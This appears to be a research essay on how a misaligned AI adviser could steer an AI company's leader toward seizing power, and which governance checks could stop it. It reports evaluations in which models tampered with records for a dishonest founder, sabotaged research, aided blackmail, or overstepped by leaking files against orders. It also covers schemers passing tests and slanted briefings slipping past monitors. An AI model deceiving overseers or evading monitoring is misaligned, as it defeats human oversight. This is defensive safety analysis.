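Anthropic has also changed how it describes its models' hacking of outside systems. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that a configuration mistake explained these incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retreated from this claim. In a separate assessment of several such incidents, Anthropic calls Claude's actions misaligned, but adds that Claude kept to the exercises it was given and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. An AI that was steering a leader would at least need to hide evidence.

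### Written rules against helping with a power grab

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells Claude to refuse to help any person or small group gain extreme power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Its reasoning is similar to Forethought's argument that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs.

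The constitution gives Claude several ways to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, including whether the process is widely seen as fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Under the constitution, Claude should also suspect that somebody has manipulated it if it finds itself convinced that helping someone gain such power would be good.

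OpenAI's Model Spec is less specific about seizures of power. In versions from late 2025, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used, and to not letting anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or weaken participation in civic life. Other rules would apply to many steps in a coup. Lynch and colleagues quote one that requires models to refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour, and another that forbids them from pursuing additional goals, such as enforcing the law.

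Under these rules, an OpenAI model should refuse an illegal order from a chief executive but should not report the chief executive to the board on its own initiative. Because the refusal does not warn anyone else, the executive can try another model or describe the task differently.

The rules also apply only to models that developers have trained to follow them, and leaders control the training. Versions without the usual protections already exist for legitimate purposes. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses on its generally released models, and Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 that had never had safety training. A chief executive with access to a model that had never learned the rules would not have to persuade it to break them.

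### Helping a dishonest founder

Lynch and colleagues included a scenario in which a company leader wants help with something illegitimate, though they didn't ask models to help overthrow a board or a government. Marcus, a fictional founder, is closing his start-up. The company's files list a $35,000 payment to him as a consulting fee, and a lawyer has told him not to send investors a final figure until she approves it.

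In the main example, GPT-5.5 sent the unapproved figure to all 11 investors. When one questioned the figure, the model drafted a reply that left out the payment to Marcus. Marcus then called the line about the payment "outdated/confusing", and the model removed it from the accounts. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to imply that the board had approved the fee.

The table shows how often some of the models altered or created company records that could hide evidence against Marcus, and how often they secretly sabotaged the research project.

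| Model | Tampered with records for the founder | Secretly sabotaged the research project |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

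Most of these models were much more likely to help a dishonest leader than to deceive an honest one. That fits the view that the leader is the greater danger, at least for now. But 20 runs can't establish that a model is safe. A model that never tampered with records in those runs might still do so up to about 16% of the time in the same scenario. The researchers also developed the scenario mainly by testing it on two models, so a low score for another model may only mean that they hadn't found what would make it misbehave.

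In a related scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. This is much closer to a power grab inside a company, although it happened in a simulation and the user was already looking for leverage.

The order of Marcus's requests may matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 refused the one task that was plainly a forgery, but only after doing several smaller ones that served the same purpose. A leader planning a coup would rarely need to ask for help with it explicitly. A model that reliably refuses to "help overthrow the board" might still summarize a director's expenses, change who receives security alerts, and draft a contract with the army, because each of these tasks has innocent uses.

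Models can also fail in the opposite direction. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud, passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer and warned investors against relying on his notice, even though he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count this as misbehaviour because the model took an irreversible step on its own judgement and might have been wrong. Such behaviour would be a risk to a would-be coup leader, but also to an innocent executive whose files looked suspicious.

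### Why a refusal is weak evidence

When a model refuses to help with a simulated coup, testers learn something about it if it is honest, but very little if it is concealing its aims. A scheming AI is also likely to refuse, because it would lose the trust it needs if it helped.

Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model is hiding its aims, and they expect an honest model to refuse in 95% of tests. If a scheming model would refuse equally often, one refusal leaves the chance at 5%. If it would refuse only 80% of the time, one refusal lowers the chance to about 4%. Testers could run a thousand similar tests and learn little more, because a model that recognises one as a test may recognise them all.

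Models already recognise some tests. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model decided to follow the user's preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the user's and grader's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. These models did the right thing, but for a reason that might not apply outside a test.

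Asking a model what it would do has a similar weakness, since Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it had acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated.

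### What the risk assessments cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers how a misaligned model inside an organisation could cause a catastrophe by manipulating the organisation's systems or decisions. It examines eight routes, including sabotaging safety research, corrupting the data used to train later models and undermining decisions within major governments. Steering Anthropic's own leaders would fit the report's general description of the risk but isn't one of the eight routes. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

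Much of the argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If that is true, the lack of evidence of a serious plot is reassuring. Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause great harm, and that monitors would catch at least one.

This works less well for an adviser. Suppose monitors have a 1% chance of flagging any one slanted briefing. They would be 99% likely to flag at least one of 500 briefings, but only 39% likely to flag any of 50. Far fewer than 50 might be enough to sway a leader who is already suspicious of the board. Average rates of dishonesty can be misleading for the same reason. Monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two outputs in a million, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation. But few people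 would call a true but one-sided briefing clearly dishonest, and one such briefing might be enough.

Anthropic acknowledges in the report's list of limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find. One example would be an AI that behaved well with everyone except the chief executive.

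Anthropic also argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, partly because few people would have a motive to create it. That is plausible for most employees, but a leader who wanted a model with a secret loyalty would have a strong motive.

Other assessments have left out parts of the threat. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) excluded threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role, so it didn't cover an alliance between a model and a leader. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It excluded indirect ways of undermining human control, according to a third-party summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026).

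METR also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, working only from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's best guess was that the risk is indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

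If limited capability is the main protection, the risk will grow as models improve, unless safeguards and alignment improve too. Steering a leader may also require less capability than other routes to catastrophe, since a leader can switch off security systems that a model would otherwise have to defeat.

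## Which leaders and advisory arrangements are most exposed

A slanted briefing that gets past a company's monitors still has to influence its reader, and some leaders are probably easier to influence than others. How a company organises advice may matter even more, because it determines whether anyone can correct the leader.

### Powerful people and advice

Psychologists have found that power makes people less willing to take advice, which might seem to protect a chief executive from a scheming adviser. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports this pattern in four studies. In one, 208 people about to start business school reported how much power they had at work, and their coworkers rated how open they were to colleagues' opinions. Those who reported more power were rated slightly less open to advice.

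The other three studies used guessing tasks and measured how far people moved towards an adviser's answer:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who guesses $20, hears $30 and settles on $22 has given the advice a weight of 0.2.

In an online experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Each then wrote about a time they had power, a time they lacked it or, in the control group, their recent meals. They were then shown guesses that supposedly came from another participant but were correct to the nearest dollar. People who wrote about having power gave this advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

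In the last experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees, with advice of varying quality from real people. The final estimates of those who had written about having power were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the others. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported much larger effects. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, then saw the guesses of an adviser described as either average or among the best 5%. The table shows how often participants ignored the adviser completely. The last two rows come from a separate experiment, in which all participants had written about having power and expected either to compete or to cooperate with the adviser afterwards.

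| Participants | Ignored an average adviser | Ignored an expert adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about lacking power | 31.0% | 6.7% |
| Wrote about having power | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Had power, expected to compete | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| Had power, expected to cooperate | 36% | 15.1% |

Tost and colleagues think that powerful people dismiss an expert's advice because the expert threatens their standing, which makes them feel competitive and more confident. This doesn't happen if they see the expert as a partner.

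These figures call for extra caution. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies misconduct, and this paper was not among the four that the bloggers at Data Colada challenged in 2023. See and colleagues, who worked without Gino, found a smaller effect in the same direction. The guessing tasks in both papers gave people a brief feeling of power, which is very different from running a company for years.

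### Advice that agrees with the leader

These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence that flattery sways chief executives, because the guessing experiments can't show how powerful people respond to an adviser who agrees with them. They tested only advice that differed from the participant's own answer. When the two are the same, the formula divides by zero, so Tost and colleagues dropped the few guesses where this happened.

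Confidence probably explains both findings. In See and colleagues' studies, power made people more confident, and more confident people took less advice. Agreement and praise also make people more confident, so an AI that agrees with a chief executive could make them less receptive to everyone who disagrees, even if it doesn't change the executive's views.

An AI may also avoid the rivalry that human experts provoke. It isn't competing for anyone's job, and a leader can think of it as a tool or a loyal assistant. If so, its expertise could count in its favour, as advisers' expertise did with participants who expected to cooperate. This is a guess, because the advisers in these experiments were all presented as human.

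Power therefore seems to protect leaders against an AI that argues for something new, but not against one that encourages them to go further in a direction they already favour. Even the protection against new ideas may wear off with repetition. If an adviser keeps recommending the same course, and the leader moves 19% of the remaining distance towards it each time, the leader will have moved 88% of the way after ten conversations. Someone who moves 28% each time will have gone only slightly further, to 96%. Real leaders might stop moving once they had heard the argument, but an AI could keep finding new arguments.

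### Narcissism and praise

Leaders also differ in how they respond to praise. *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2011) studies 152 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2006. It treats narcissism, an inflated view of oneself and a need to have it confirmed, as a trait that everyone has to some degree. It estimates each chief executive's narcissism from four indirect signs, such as the prominence of their photograph in the annual report. It also examines how much each company spent on acquisitions, research and equipment after good and bad years, and after favourable press coverage of its chief executive.

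Less narcissistic chief executives spent more after a good year and less after a bad one. Spending by more narcissistic ones depended less on results and more on praise in the press. Narcissism alone had no significant effect on spending, and awards from the media made no detectable difference.

A second study covered 131 acquisitions between 2001 and 2008, in which buyers paid an average of 33% above the target's earlier share price. Praise again had a stronger effect on narcissistic chief executives, who paid more after receiving it. But this time there was no clear sign that they responded less than others to their own company's results.

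Narcissistic leaders could be unusually exposed to a flattering AI if praise makes them bolder and poor results don't make them more cautious. They may also be harder to supervise. The Strategic Management Society's *Understanding how CEO narcissism can shape risk taking* reports research in which narcissistic chief executives were good at controlling what their boards paid attention to.

This evidence is still indirect, because the praise came from journalists and the spending was legal and ordinary. The findings are also averages over many companies, so a board can't use them to tell whether its own chief executive is dangerous. A leader's situation may matter as much as their personality. Even a leader who isn't narcissistic has a reason to welcome bad advice if they already suspect a rival or expect to lose their job.

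### Arrangements that leave a leader uncorrected

The most exposed leader relies on a single AI adviser for everything. If that adviser is wrong about a rival, the leader has nothing to compare its answer with, and the same error can affect its advice about security, staffing and strategy. A board can change how its chief executive gets advice more easily than it can change the chief executive's personality.

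Exclusive access makes this worse, because nobody else can ask an equally capable model the same question. Forethought's report on coups recommends that AI companies share their strongest systems with several independent groups, partly for this reason. A director who could question the same model might find that it describes the rival quite differently to different people.

Replacing staff with AI also leaves fewer people to raise an alarm. Suppose five employees see a plan, and each has a 30% chance of recognising that something is wrong and telling a director. The chance that at least one does so is 83%, compared with 30% if only one employee sees the plan.

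When one model both writes and checks a report, the check may repeat the original error. People at AI companies already review very little of what agents do. Pistillo and colleagues expect misalignment to be harder to detect in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks. For example, an AI that set research priorities could steer a company towards designs that would be hard to monitor.

Secrecy can disable every other protection, because colleagues can't correct a plan they have never seen. A chief executive may have a good reason to keep a plan secret, such as a threat from foreign spies, but a misaligned adviser would also have good reason to recommend secrecy.

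### Why staff repeat the leader's opinion

Staff may fail to correct a leader even if they are still there and know the facts. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) attributes this to how companies reward work.

1. A manager often can't measure the quality of an analyst's work directly, so the manager compares the analyst's conclusion with their own.
2. Rewarding agreement encourages the analyst to work hard. Both are studying the same question, so careful work should usually bring their answers closer together.
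3. If the analyst can guess the manager's opinion, however, it is easier to move the report towards that opinion than to do the work.

Suppose an analyst's evidence suggests that a competitor will release a new model in 12 months, while the manager expects it in four. If the analyst doesn't know the manager's view, their honest estimate is also their best guess of the manager's estimate. But an analyst who has heard the manager say "four months" will earn more by reporting a figure close to that.

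The manager then mostly gets their own opinion back. Stronger rewards make workers try harder but also conform more, so Prendergast finds that a company may do best to avoid incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. The model also predicts more centralised decisions. A leader has little reason to delegate to people who only repeat what the leader already believes.

An AI trained on people's approval, like a human analyst, has an incentive to tell leaders what they want to hear. If it can also read the chief executive's email, it will know the executive's opinions far better than an analyst would. Leaders can reduce the problem by asking for written advice before they reveal what they think. This works well with a new consultant, but poorly with an AI that has read years of their messages.

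### Competing advisers

Another remedy is to hire a second adviser who wants something different. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works if advisers can leave out facts but can't lie about them.

In some cases, a leader can learn the truth from just one such adviser. Suppose an AI wants a chief executive to believe that its agents caused few security incidents last month. It can disclose the true number, which is at most ten, or say nothing. A sceptical executive will assume that silence means ten, so the AI does better to disclose any lower number. The executive therefore always learns the truth, because the AI stays silent only if the number is ten.

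But the executive has to know that the number exists and what the AI wants them to believe. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advisers doesn't generally make up for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or badly informed. A leader steered by a misaligned AI is badly informed in a crucial way, because they don't know what the AI wants.

Competition between advisers works much better if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) restate Milgrom and Roberts's condition that, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser must want it known.

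The effect is clearest with the chief executive who starts out 30% sure of a plot and will act at 50%. An AI adviser that chose an oversensitive search could make this executive act in 60 of 100 companies, although only 30 had real plots. The accused director may also be able to order inquiries.

1. The AI's search raises an alarm, which leaves the chief executive exactly 50% sure and ready to act.
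2. The director orders an inquiry that will usually lower the figure to 49% and will occasionally prove the plot. It stops the chief executive from acting 98% of the time.
3. The AI can respond with another inquiry, which will usually raise the figure from 49% back to 50%.

As long as the chief executive has any doubt, one adviser has a reason to investigate further. The searching continues until the chief executive knows the truth and so acts only in the 30 companies with real plots. If both advisers had wanted the director gone, they would have stopped after the first search, and the chief executive would have acted in 60 companies.

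An AI adviser's misalignment is especially hard to uncover. The adviser has reason to hide it, as do other copies with the same goal, and a leader who is already plotting with its help may not want to know. Uncovering it takes someone outside that circle, such as a safety researcher, who wants to find out and has enough access to do so.

### Multiple advocacy

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system he called multiple advocacy, in which officials who disagree argue their cases in front of the US president, who then decides. A neutral manager makes sure each side has a capable advocate and finds someone to argue for an unpopular option if nobody volunteers.

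George thought this would work only if the president took part, there was enough time for a real debate, and the advocates had roughly equal information, staff and skill at persuasion. He also described ways advice goes wrong. For example, advisers may settle their differences in private and present a unanimous recommendation, or a president may depend on a single channel of information.

An AI company could easily fail to meet these conditions without noticing. Suppose the head of safety, the chief lawyer and the finance director argue about whether to suspend a board member. If all three used the same model to prepare, they may disagree about what to do but rely on the same factual errors. If the chief executive has a much stronger model than they do, they can't debate the chief executive on equal terms. The neutral manager is also much less useful if an AI chooses the participants and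 writes the agenda.

A proper debate might take several days, so a leader who believes there is an emergency will be tempted to skip it. Multiple advocacy is therefore weakest against a manufactured crisis, unless the company has agreed in advance which decisions require it.

### Other checks and what they cost

A company can give several senior employees the right to contact directors without going through the chief executive or an AI assistant. When something looks wrong, contacting them might take only an hour. This safeguard fails if those employees get their information from the same model as the chief executive, or if the chief executive can dismiss them before they speak. Their pay and promotion should not depend on the chief executive alone, or they may become yes-men.

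Asking another company's model to review important advice may take minutes, although agreeing on how to protect confidential information could take weeks. The review helps more when the models have different weaknesses. If each reviewer misses 40% of slanted briefings, three reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would all miss the same briefing about 6% of the time, while three copies of one model would do so 40% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a weakness they all share, all three would miss the same briefing about 21% of the time. Models from different companies may share weaknesses because they learned from similar text, or because one learned from another's answers. They could also share an aim, such as avoiding retraining, without communicating.

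**Shared records of advice.** If directors can read what an AI told the chief executive, they can compare it with what the AI told other people. The record takes almost no time to keep, but directors need time to read it. It is useless if the chief executive has a private version of the model that keeps no logs, or if directors see only a summary written by an AI. Executives may also avoid asking sensible questions if they expect a court to read them later. Giving the full record to one trusted director, who can search it when there is a reason, would reduce that problem.

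**Two-person approval.** A company can require two people to approve a dangerous step, such as switching off monitoring or changing whose instructions the next model follows. The second person offers little protection if they work for the first or rely on the same AI briefing. A leader can also get around the rule by dividing a plan into steps that are each too small to need approval. The rule might delay a decision by a few hours or a day, and agents that were already causing harm could do more in that time. A better version would let any one of several people pause the agents but require two to restart them or loosen their restrictions.

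The delay from these checks seems manageable if a company applies them only to its most serious decisions. Applying them to everything that tens of thousands of agents do would be impossible. Suppose the company makes 20 serious decisions a year, and each check takes two days. It would lose 40 days, or 11% of the year, if all other work stopped during every check, but most work would continue. Even a short delay can be hard to accept in a close race, though, as it is for OpenBrain's leaders in *AI 2027*.

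A chief executive could also remove the checks. Forethought acknowledges a real risk that a powerful leader would remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It thinks some would survive, including government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, because no leader can remove them alone. It also recommends security that holds even against senior executives. In an AI company, that would mean even the chief executive's account couldn't switch off monitoring or change a model's training without leaving a trace.

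### Who could stop a chief executive at Anthropic or OpenAI

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. A Fortune article that month about its dual-class share structure describes two main centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this majority once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

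Public shareholders have almost no power to stop Anthropic's chief executive, a co-founder. The directors elected by the trust are the most important formal check, since boards can normally dismiss a chief executive. The trustees can't directly own stock, so they have less to gain personally from the company's dominance. The other founders are a second check. They understand the technology and may notice unusual behaviour sooner than an outside director, but they have worked closely with the chief executive for years and may rely on the same AI. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so a plotter might try to weaken the trust before doing anything more obvious.

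When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation's safety and security committee can also halt the release of a model. At the time, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, though the chair of the safety committee sat only on the foundation's board. An adviser who misled the company's directors would therefore mislead most of the foundation's directors too.

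The employee protests that brought Altman back in 2023 show that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to remove one. If AI does most of the company's work, employees who threaten to leave have less influence, which could help a board keep a dismissed chief executive out. But if the AI workforce obeys the chief executive, the person the board dismisses may still control the company's systems.

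### Whether anyone would know in time

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

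These evaluators could be very useful because they don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. METR, for example, has already raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. But an evaluator who studies how models behave might never see the advice a chief executive receives unless the agreed scope includes it. Evaluators can also only warn people, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change.

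A chief executive could switch off monitoring in an afternoon, but warnings can take months to arrive and may come too late. METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment came out on 20 October and concerned the risk as of July. Philadelphia's police did not learn for more than two months that Claude had sent them a false tip.

An employee who receives the order is therefore more likely to stop a seizure of power than a published evaluation is. That employee needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to reverse the order. It would also help to alert the directors and the embedded evaluators automatically whenever anyone switches off monitoring or deploys a model without the usual tests. The alert would have to run on a system that neither the chief executive nor the AI workforce could change.

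### The dispute over giving AI power

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which an Axios article called "surrendering human free will". Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

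Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but an adviser can gain influence just by completing tasks. For example, if an AI writes a briefing, ranks candidates for a board seat and drafts a security order, and a leader approves the results without much thought, the AI may have a large influence on who governs the company.

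Keeping humans in charge protects against this threat only if several people can examine the AI's advice and overrule a leader who follows it. The principle doesn't specify which humans should be in charge, so a chief executive who seized a government could sincerely say that a human was in control.

### Warning signs

A board member who notices one of these signs should first look for an ordinary explanation. Several signs together are more worrying, especially if the chief executive resists a check that would take only a day.

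| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Several reports warn of the same enemy | The threat is real | Have a person trace each report to its original evidence and count the separate sources |
| The chief executive wants private, unlogged use of the strongest model | Legal confidentiality or fear of leaks | Offer a sealed log that an independent director can open; see whether the chief executive accepts |
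| An AI's advice keeps giving it more access or computing power | The work really needs them | Give staff and a separately built model the same problem without the AI's proposal, and compare their solutions |
| Someone switches off monitoring in an emergency | The monitor is faulty or slowing urgent repairs | Set a time for it to restart, and require two people to approve any extension |
| People who question the AI lose their jobs or access | Poor performance or a normal reorganisation | Interview them privately and check whether the case against them came from the AI |
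| The AI gives the chief executive and a director different accounts | They asked different questions | Put the same question to it from both accounts and compare the full records |
| A drastic decision can't wait for the board | Waiting would cause serious harm | Ask what would happen in the next 24 hours, and take a temporary step that the board can reverse |
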